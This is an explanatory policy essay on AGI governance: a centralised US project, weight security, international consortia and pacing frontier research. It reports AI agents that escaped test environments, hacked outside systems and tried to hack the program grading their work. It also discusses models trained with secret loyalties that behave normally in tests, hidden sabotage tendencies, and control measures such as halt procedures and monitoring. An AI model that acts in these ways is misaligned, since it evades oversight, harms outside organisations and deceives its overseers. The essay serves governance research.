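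The Defense Production Act could probably take Washington further towards a government-led project than any other existing law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how the president might use it. The president would first compel AI companies to accept contracts for national defence, then use a second power in the Act, over the distribution of materials, services and facilities, to direct the country's AI chips to the project. Nobody outside the project would then have enough compute to train a frontier model. The companies would still belong to their shareholders, but the result would be close to nationalisation.

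A literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but whether a president could do it in practice without Congress or the courts is disputed. One discouraging precedent is from 1952, during the Korean War, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

### Building brakes into the project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. She proposes seven safety features in case it does, and several of them concern how quickly a warning reaches someone who can act on it.

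Suppose an engineer notices that a model is trying to break out of its training environment. Under the proposed design, any member of the technical staff can halt the run through one designated colleague, who has no contact with the model so that it can't manipulate them. The engineer then has perhaps an hour to justify the halt to the project's auditors and risk monitors, which keeps a saboteur from using the system to stop work for long. If the auditors and monitors find the threat credible, the board and a senior official hear of it within several more hours, and the board decides whether training resumes.

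A model would also have to pass checkpoints before training, after the first phase of training, before anyone in the project used it, and each time it gained access to new systems. At every checkpoint, the developers would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. Nuclear regulators in the United States similarly require reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The model could proceed only if a supermajority of the board, made up of civilian technical experts, approved it. The board would have legal powers from Congress, and far more authority than the Manhattan Project gave its scientists, four of whom advised a committee that was free to ignore them.

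The other features include a specialised inspector general and a team that only estimates risk, so that the people who want to go ahead do not also assess the danger. A geopolitics division would track rivals and prepare for crises such as the theft of model weights or a threat of attack. A separate laboratory would work on ways to verify a future treaty, with lighter secrecy so that foreigners could take part. The board would also limit how much research AI systems may do by themselves.

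Hastings-Woodhouse sees one advantage in a single project, which is that it can set a threshold for stopping that no domestic competitor can undercut. She notes that Anthropic's safety policy lets the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer gets ahead. But she doubts that anyone will be able to write a convincing safety case for very advanced models by the time they are ready to train, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause. The design looks weakest here, because the board could vote to continue even if the project correctly detects that it has reached the threshold. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note comparing one merged project with several competing ones, argues that if the government founds the project to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment may become politically harder even with a comfortable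 lead.

### Racing at home and with China

A merger reduces racing among Western laboratories, though perhaps by less than it seems. Teams inside one project can compete too, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. Forethought also points out that competition sometimes improves safety. Rivals have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

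The model by Armstrong and his co-authors, described in the previous section, gives a rough estimate of how a merger would affect the risk. With five teams, four American and one Chinese, enmity of 0.5 and everyone's capabilities public, the chance of disaster is 45 percent. If the four American teams merge and nothing else changes, it falls to 23 percent. But if the merger turns a commercial contest into a national one and enmity rises to 1, the chance is 42 percent, which eliminates nearly all of the benefit. The model ignores the extra strength of the merged team, so the percentages mean little, but they show how much the case for merging depends on how Beijing reacts.

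The hopeful view is that pooling American compute would lengthen the American lead and so leave more time to be careful. A project with an eight-month lead could pause for six months and still be ahead, while one with a fourteen-month lead could pause for a year. Going faster now could therefore let the project slow down at the most dangerous stage.

Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that the lead would grow. China might respond by centralising its own development, and might do so more efficiently. An American project would probably be more bureaucratic than the companies it replaced and might produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to hold the project back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Forethought doesn't reach a firm view on the net effect, but its best guess is that the race between the two countries would intensify.

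The effect on national security risk depends largely on why the government centralises AI development. A project that Washington set up to make AI safer, and described that way, might alarm Beijing less than one whose stated aim was to win the AI race. Given how American politicians talk about AI, the second kind seems more likely.

### Would the weights be safer?

Protection against theft is the most concrete benefit a state could offer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, sets out five security levels for model weights, each defined by the kind of attacker a laboratory could probably stop.

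| Security level | Attackers a laboratory could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The gap between the last two levels is very large. Nevo and colleagues describe a top-priority operation as about a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Hastings-Woodhouse cites their finding that private companies may be unable to stop such attackers without government help. A government can vet staff, guard buildings and share intelligence about the attackers' methods.

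Public evidence suggests that the companies have been well short of level 5. When Anthropic tightened security for its most capable model in May 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that targeted the company specifically. Security may have improved since then. The auditors due by the end of December could help outsiders judge whether it has, if their work covers theft and the companies publish the results.

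A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them with. But a very large project might employ so many people in so many buildings that thieves would have more ways in than they had with the separate companies. It would also be a more tempting target, and Forethought expects attacks on it to be more serious and to start earlier. The US government could also improve security without merging the companies, by helping them or requiring them to meet a high standard.

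Critics of Forethought's analysis object that it compares a powerful merged project with several weaker companies at the same date, so the project attracts more thieves. They argue that the harm a stolen model can do depends more on its capabilities than on when it is stolen. They would instead compare a merged project with a company at the same level of capability, even if the company gets there later.

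An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a serious Chinese attempt to steal model weights succeeds 40 percent of the time against the leading company and 20 percent of the time against a better-defended national project. China makes one attempt in the year after a model reaches level A, and three in the year after a model reaches the more dangerous level B. The project reaches B in January 2029, when the leading company is only at A, and the company reaches B a year later. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds within the year.

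| Comparison | Leading company | National project |
|---|---|---|
| Same date (January 2029) | 40% (level A, one attempt) | 49% (level B, three attempts) |
| Same capability (level B) | 78% (three attempts) | 49% (three attempts) |

The merger makes theft more likely when the comparison is made on the same date, but much less likely when it is made at the same level of capability. The project and its defences are the same in both comparisons.

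A good reply from Forethought's side is that the number of theft attempts might not depend on capability alone. If Washington pools the country's compute and announces a race to AGI, Beijing may conclude that AGI matters more than anything else and that the United States intends to dominate. It might then make seven attempts against the project at level B, instead of the three it would have made against a company. That would raise the chance of theft to 79 percent and eliminate the project's advantage.

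The same-capability comparison seems better for judging how well a project guards a dangerous model. But it leaves out the added risk of reaching level B a year early, when defences against stolen models may be less ready, so that risk has to be counted separately. A merged project also might not reach level B any sooner. It could find it easier to stop and study a worrying result, because no domestic competitor would overtake it in the meantime.

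Forethought concludes that centralising AI development would do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China. Better security might stop a criminal group altogether, but a determined and well-funded state would respond by trying harder.

### How one project could make a coup easier

As AI takes over work that soldiers and officials might refuse to do, a coup needs fewer willing people. A single national project would make a coup easier still. When several companies are at the frontier, each has a commercial reason to sell its best systems before a competitor does, so Congress, the courts, newspapers and state governments can buy AI nearly as good as anything the White House has. A national project would not be under this commercial pressure, so its leaders could keep the best systems for themselves. They could ask an AI to plan the takeover, find the officers most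 likely to resist and draft the legal justification, and nobody outside the project would have comparable AI to detect the plan or oppose it.

Forethought also worries that a few insiders might train a model with a secret loyalty to one person, while making it behave normally in every test. If the armed forces and civil service then adopted the model, that person would have models serving them throughout the state without having to recruit anyone. Competing companies employ experts with the skill and motive to expose a secret loyalty. In a merged project, most of those experts would work for the organisation that was hiding it.

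The merger would also bring the project closer to the government. Officials would work with frontier developers in any case, but a president can follow one project much more closely than five. The project would gain access to state resources, and it and the government would become less able to check each other.

Forethought discusses several checks. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, which would spread access. It could also require the project to disclose its capabilities and risk analyses, and forbid it to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media. The board and inspector general that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would also help, although she treats concentration of power as outside the scope of her report. She limits the board to technical safety, partly so that it does not become a centre of power itself.

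All of these checks are rules that a government can repeal. If a national project stopped selling its best product, it would break only its own policy, whereas a company would lose customers to a competitor. Forethought has seen no plan that comes close to being sufficient to make a centralised project respect its checks once it held enormous power.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman suggest building one check into the AI itself. They think a superintelligence would have to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. But an AI that sometimes refuses its operators is also harder for them to correct, so a safeguard against a coup could increase the risk of losing control of it.

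Forethought tentatively judges that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It stresses how uncertain this is, and says readers should not be very confident that centralising would be good. The judgement also depends on how bad the alternative is. If AI speeds up AI research and one company pulls far ahead, the country could end up with a single dominant project anyway, under private control. A public project with strong checks might then be safer. So far, three American companies remain close together at the front.

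### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Forethought leaves open whether the United States should race at all. *The Manhattan Trap* argues against racing, using two premises held by people who want to race. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to whichever state built it first. The second is that states are rational, care most about survival and understand what superintelligence means.

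If both are true, China will see an American project as a threat to its existence and has reason to stop it by spying, sabotage or force, as in the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction. Successful spying lets China keep up. If American security is good enough to prevent spying, an attack becomes more tempting. Katzke and Futerman see three ways out. China might not understand the stakes, but then the United States has no race to win. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely because it needs enormous data centres. Or China might think it could win the race itself, in which case the race is close and the United States has no time to spare for safety.

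The same premises also imply that loss of control is more dangerous. Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if it improves very fast, because rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. Rapid improvement leaves researchers less time to develop methods of control, and an AI able to defeat the world's armies could also defeat the army of the state that built it.

Even if the United States avoided both war and loss of control, a project meant to defend democracy would still carry the danger of a seizure of power at home.

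Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China would both do better if both held back, and that each will hold back if it trusts the other enough. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, the United States can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This supports their claim that verification doesn't have to be perfect.

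However, this result depends heavily on giving the country left behind a payoff of 0. That makes being left behind only slightly worse than a race that might end in war or an uncontrolled superintelligence, although the second premise ranks being at a rival's mercy among the worst things that can happen to a state. If the payoff is −50 instead and the others stay the same, the United States should hold back only when it is at least 86 percent sure that China will too. Katzke and Futerman's own example supports a similar conclusion. A government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. Cooperation may still be possible, but it needs much better evidence of what the other side is doing than the original payoffs suggest.

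People who favour an American lead can also argue that governments act on degrees of belief, so a rival might take the stakes seriously without attacking. If Beijing thought there was a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would be decisive, that could easily justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars to keep up, but it would be a poor reason to bomb a nuclear-armed country. The United States could then face a real race without a serious risk of attack, at least for some years. Katzke and Futerman answer that a rival might try a limited strike or a cyberattack in the hope of containing the conflict, and that its confidence that superintelligence would be decisive could rise as the project neared success.

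Aschenbrenner also responds to the worry about losing control, arguing that a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down to work on safety and still stay ahead, whereas one that is level with them cannot. That is reasonable, but the project would have to choose to slow down while a rival was catching up. A lead gives no protection against the domestic danger, because the further ahead the project gets, the greater the advantage its controllers have over everyone else in the country.

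## A project shared between states

A national project would put the most powerful AI under one government, which might misuse it at home and would probably alarm its rivals. If several states owned the project together, each would have a reason to stop the others from taking it over. Proposals for a shared project differ mainly in how much control the United States would give up and whether China could join.

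### Four designs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. It would be based on the F-35 fighter program, in which foreign partners fall into three tiers and get better access to the technology if they pay more. The partners would start with a pilot, ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance and training one frontier model before they committed more money. The United States would consult its allies but make the decisions itself, so the allies' main power would be to leave. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

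Other proposals use CERN as a model. Members of this European physics laboratory near Geneva pooled money and expertise to build particle accelerators, as the think tank Chatham House notes. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes that European Union countries found an AI laboratory with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and take part only in lower-security work. Belfield points out a weakness in the comparison: rivals can share CERN because particle physics has little military use, whereas frontier AI has a great deal.

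Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its design on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the global network of communications satellites. The United States and its close partners would own most of the project, and other countries and companies could buy shares.

The most radical design is a world monopoly. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would let one international laboratory train advanced models and make it illegal for anyone else to do so. *Taking control* (2023) adds that the laboratory would be a closed site with an isolated network and security clearances for staff. Member states would order cloud companies to block any training run that used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 had already used about twenty times the proposed limit.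 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to such a ban.

| Design | Who joins | Who votes | Who holds the weights | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied partnership | The US, allied democracies and companies | Nobody formally; Washington decides | Data centres in the US, under American guard | The US first, then partners and companies |
| CERN for AI | European countries and Canada at first | National representatives, partly by investment | The laboratory, which licenses some models to trusted companies | Members, according to their tier |
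| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then other countries and companies | Countries, in proportion to their shares | The nine founders, each with an encrypted part | Shareholders, plus countries that agree not to compete |
| World monopoly (MAGIC) | Any state that signs the treaty | Member states, through the treaty | One isolated laboratory | All signatories |

A competing proposal, *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, would encourage people and institutions around the world to buy shares in AI companies instead of creating a joint laboratory. The companies would operate under rules set by governments. Supporters consider this more practical than the CERN or Intelsat models, especially if AGI arrives soon. Foreign shareholders would receive part of the profits but have little protection if a company's home government used the technology against them.

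### How an Intelsat for AGI would work

Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because the United States could have built the satellites alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States shared them mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and partly to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. The 1964 agreement gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes. Important decisions required another 12.5 percent, so the United States needed some European support. If a dispute over budgets, contracts or launches lasted more than 60 days, it needed only another 8.5 percent, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

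The AGI version would have nine founders. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the chip supply. China could join later as an ordinary member, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

| Shareholder | Share of the project |
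|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other countries and companies that buy in | 23% |

Members would invest in proportion to their shares, and the project would pay one or more private companies to develop the AI. On current trends, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much and gave away the 10 percent of shares set aside for countries in good standing, the United States would pay about $578 billion, the other founders together about $167 billion, and later investors about $256 billion.

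The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so it could make them alone, and no decision could pass without it. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, which company builds it and what principles it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The founders together would hold 67 percent, which is barely enough, so the United States would need the votes of all eight other founders or some from other members.

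Companies may buy shares but can't vote, so this balance depends on whether their shares count toward the voting total. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and those shares were excluded, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 percent, and would meet the two-thirds threshold alone. The need for six founders would then be the only real check on it.

Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that shut the centres down. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, so that nobody could decrypt them without six governments. Cryptographers know how to split a key so that any six parts recover it and any five reveal nothing. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, at least inside its own chips, so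 American forces could seize a data centre while the model was running. The shutdown switches are meant to deter this, but they would have to work on equipment that the Americans could tamper with.

The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, which is a serious gap. If Germany left after a dispute over deployment, it would still have its part of the key, access to a shutdown switch and any data centres on its soil. The other eight founders could decrypt the weights without Germany and re-encrypt them under a new key. If the United States left, it would take half the computing capacity and probably the companies that know how to build the model, and those companies could train another one.

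Petropoulos and colleagues note that CERN's members commit to funding it for at least seven years before they may withdraw. Their own blueprint would let members suspend or expel a country that passed on technology without permission. Such rules would help in a dispute over money but do little to restrain a country that left with a working AGI.

Countries outside the project would have a reason not to compete with it. Those that had not trained a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission or attacked members would be in good standing, which would entitle them to part of the profits, restricted access to models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. If India, as a non-member, trained a model above that limit without permission, the members could vote to end its good standing and cut it off from AI-related trade. This threat is strong against a country that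 imports its chips, but weaker against China, where Meituan has already trained a large model entirely on Chinese chips. If China continued anyway, the members' remaining options would be sabotage, force or a separate bargain.

The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips from a shared project. Its allies could also threaten to withhold these. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need. Forethought thinks the United States is more likely to agree to one if its leaders expect AI to improve explosively, but that they are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet, which would give them less reason to share control.

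The terms of Forethought's treaty would be temporary, as Intelsat's were. In 1973 a new Intelsat agreement capped the American vote at 40 percent. Forethought's treaty would be replaced by a permanent one within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But when the United States accepted the Intelsat cap, it still needed other countries to host ground stations for its satellites. A country that controlled AGI might need much less from its partners, and so have little reason to accept a smaller share.

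### The plan to share atomic energy

In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission on atomic energy, and the United States needed a policy to present to it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee on the subject. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the committee's expert advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March, proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for bombs. It rejected the simplest solution, in which states would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. The same mines and plants could serve power stations or weapons, so inspectors would have had to judge the intentions behind every national programme. Under the proposal, states could still do less dangerous work, such as medical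 research, but a country that built its own enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto them. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working, so Moscow would have to open its territory while only the Americans had the bomb. The Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and setting up controls afterwards, which would have required Washington to disarm before it could check on anyone else. The commission approved the American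 plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council because the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from this history and from later nuclear policy. The causes of failure mentioned in these works include the growing hostility of the Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the works reviewed, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Baruch's changes made that easier to believe, but the original version might well have failed too. Stalin already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one, and he was unlikely to let foreigners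 run Soviet mines.

### Which obstacles return with AI

A project in which the United States has 52 percent of the votes and China is not a founder would invite the objection Moscow made in 1946. The order of steps would again be a problem, because China would have to stop training its largest models before it knew whether it would receive the promised benefits.

In 1946, however, only the United States had the bomb, whereas Chinese AI models now trail American ones by months. The United States would therefore give up less by sharing, but China would also have less need of what it offered. The danger is also more disputed. Hiroshima had shown that atomic bombs worked, while experts still disagree about whether superintelligence is coming and what it would do.

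Private companies are a new obstacle to a shared project because they own the leading models and already earn billions from them. Another is that a thief can copy a model's weights onto a disk, which isn't possible with a uranium plant, and an international authority couldn't undo the leak.

AI is easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because fewer companies supply the equipment. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of nuclear equipment under export control, but only one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips. However, chips are a less reliable sign of danger than enrichment plants, because developers are learning to train capable models with less computation. A fixed limit on computation therefore allows increasingly powerful systems over time. Hausenloy and colleagues would keep lowering the limit, but they accept that this may eventually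 stop working.

Even a failed plan can be useful later. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in Hatz's review, argue that the shock of the atomic bomb made governments seriously consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive. Forethought worked out its treaty in detail partly because an AI crisis might create a similar opportunity but leave little time to design a treaty.

### Reassurance, spies and delay

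Belfield argues that a joint project would frighten rivals less than a national one. A president who planned a surprise attack using AI would have to persuade or deceive several governments and companies. The project would also have to tell its members when a training run was starting and how large it was, and it could pass some of this information to Beijing. This is a good argument about surprise attacks, but it is less convincing about domination, because a coalition can pursue that openly.

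*Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that a consortium would have more military and economic power than one country, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. Outsiders would find it harder to force the project to share its weights, so its members would be safer from threats. But China would lose one of its few ways to restore the balance if it fell behind.

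China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. That could change if the United States and eight partners announced a monopoly on AGI. There is also little racing among these nine countries for a shared project to end, since nearly all of their leading AI companies are American. The most important race, the one with China, would end only if China joined the project or stopped racing.

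More members also mean more people who could betray the project. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with British citizenship who passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 5 percent chance each year of recruiting a well-placed spy in any one member country. With nine members, the chance of at least one spy is 37 percent. One spy might be enough to steal a valuable research idea. To steal the stored weights, the service would need spies in six countries, and if its chances in each were independent, the probability would be about one in a million. Splitting the key therefore protects the stored weights very well, but it doesn't protect research ideas and gives little protection to a model that is already running.

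Belfield proposes keeping the computers in the United States and letting American agencies run security, as they do for other secrets shared with allies. This would reduce the danger from spies but return physical control to the country that the allies were supposed to check. The strictest precautions, such as intrusive vetting and windowless offices, would also make it harder to recruit researchers.

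Joint projects are often slow. The F-35 is notorious for delays and rising costs, and the European Union's supercomputing organisation, EuroHPC, had only 36 staff in 2023 after trouble with recruitment. An AI project that moved at this pace could lose its lead, and with it the time its members had hoped to spend on safety. Delay is more useful when members are deciding whether to release a dangerous model. Under Forethought's rules, a model stays unreleased until enough members agree.

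Shared control probably helps most against a seizure of power at home. A president can repeal a domestic safeguard with the help of a compliant legislature, but changing Forethought's proposed treaty would take the consent of five other founders. The draft also calls for limits on the AI's principles so that it isn't loyal to one country or person. Belfield's partnership offers less protection, because the allies have no votes and could apply pressure only by threatening to leave.

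The risk of losing control of AI depends more on how the project uses its time than on who owns it. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to begin with models no more capable than existing ones, prove them safe and only then move slowly to stronger ones. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop. They concede that a single laboratory might try fewer approaches to safety than many would, and suggest that a small network of laboratories could help. The allied designs have no rule this strict, and Forethought's project would eventually build superintelligence.

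### What governments have done so far

Europe has taken the clearest steps towards a shared laboratory. In 2025 the European Commission announced RAISE, a scheme to support AI in science. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the CERN blueprint, thought RAISE could become the laboratory's research hub. A critic in Science|Business's *The European Commission is playing with words* replied that the Commission's initiatives fell far short of the CERN model.

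On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be non-profit, with €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it has initial funding of over €1 billion and should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

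That is about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought a CERN for AI would need. EFAI's founders want to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers, not to end a race, and President Macron told the Paris conference that Europeans could "win this race", as Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports. A successful EFAI would make Europe more independent but also add a competitor.

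A week earlier, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden had agreed to set up a joint AI defence centre. The centre will share good practice and try to anticipate advances in AI, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026). This is a much smaller commitment than building frontier models together.

Support for international oversight is wider. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission, called for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, check compliance and call states together when AI passed agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands signed. Forethought would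 also make the United States, Britain and Japan founders of its project, but they did not sign, and neither did China.

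## Slowing the frontier without giving up the lead

American companies could also slow down without waiting for a treaty or a joint laboratory. Supporters call this pacing, which means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to use AI. A company that paced itself would keep selling its existing models and spend some of the time and compute it saved on safety and security. That should reduce the chance that anyone loses control of AI, but it might let China catch up. Much of the debate is therefore about how much the United States can slow down without losing its lead.

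### How pacing became a mainstream proposal

Calls to pause or slow AI go back to at least 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that those calls made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares slowing down to study those models with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models could deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers had dangerous behavior to study.

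In June 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted a mechanism for leading developers and governments to slow or pause frontier development together. The next month, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted this effort because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

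Over the summer, AI agents from several companies escaped their test environments, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing their goals, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). OpenAI's agents, which caused the most alarm, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into government systems in Australia. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. Amodei describes the agents that broke into Hugging Face as a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed its own members for the group and tried to hack the program that graded its work.

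These incidents are good evidence that a system doesn't need malice to act against its operators' wishes, which is one part of the argument about loss of control. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and getting out of a test environment is much easier than surviving a determined effort to shut the agents down. Amodei replies that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

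Amodei gave this as one of his two reasons for slowing down in his essay of 12 September. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who agreed within hours. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and Parekh writes that Washington called the idea a hoax.

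Seventeen days later, Amodei, Musk and Huang all signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with the heads of Google and Meta and OpenAI's president. Besides outside audits and board oversight, the accord asks companies to monitor their models during training and use, partly to make sure the models do not hack other systems in unintended ways, according to Mascellino. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it does not limit how fast companies train new models. Amodei called it "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

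On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law that would go further. He still opposes a general pause, because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and companies can learn to build it safely. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. It wants to use the time to protect the weights better and improve the models' behaviour. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Amodei wrote that such a delay "is very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

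### How companies would slow down

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Bank supervisors in some countries work this way. Evaluators who see only a finished model can test how it behaves, but embedded ones can also see how the company trains it and whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic has hosted evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Embedded evaluators don't slow research themselves, but without them nobody outside a company could tell whether it was obeying a limit on the pace of its research.

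The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Two American companies face much the same temptation to cheat as the United States and China do, but they answer to a government that could punish whichever one broke the agreement. That government would first have to permit the agreement, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

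His most specific proposal is a waiting period. After training a model much more capable than its predecessors, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. With a 90-day wait, a company that finished a model on 1 January would keep using older models for its research until April. If the new model had a hidden tendency to sabotage its work, evaluators would have three months to find it before the model wrote any code for its successor.

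Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait for each generation of models on its own. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) calculates that if people are six generations away from losing control, these waits would add only 84 days. By the same calculation, the longer waits that Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540 days, close to the "extra year or two" that he thinks could greatly reduce the danger. Both results assume that research stops during each wait. But engineers would keep working with older models and save up ideas for the new one, so the real delay would be shorter.

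A government could also limit the compute that companies use for research, or forbid them to train and deploy new models until their safeguards catch up. CyberScoop reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. He suggests that Congress could let CAISI, the federal testing centre, decide when to stop a company. A limit on compute would be easier to check, because an auditor can count chips and hours. Deciding whether safeguards match a model's abilities takes judgement, and a company eager to go ahead will dispute the answer.

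The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already suggested stricter versions of these ideas. In August, before it had a polished plan, it published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which gives four options for regulating American companies. The group also favours an international agreement, which it describes in a scenario called AI 2040.

| | Amodei's plan | AI Futures Project's options |
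|---|---|---|
| General pause | Opposed | A temporary pause, until companies can resume under better rules |
| Research compute | A possible cap, but not his preference | At least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety work |
| AI that does AI research | A wait of 60 to 90 days for a much stronger model | Only models that finished training about nine months earlier |
| Dangerous models | No training or deployment without matching safeguards | A maximum level of risk, judged by outside assessors |

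The two minimums in the second row would leave a company with 5 percent of its compute for everything else, including secret work on more capable models. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety work. A company that disguised ordinary research as safety research would therefore hand its discoveries to competitors. But it would also hand them to China, although Lifland and colleagues allow some exceptions to publication.

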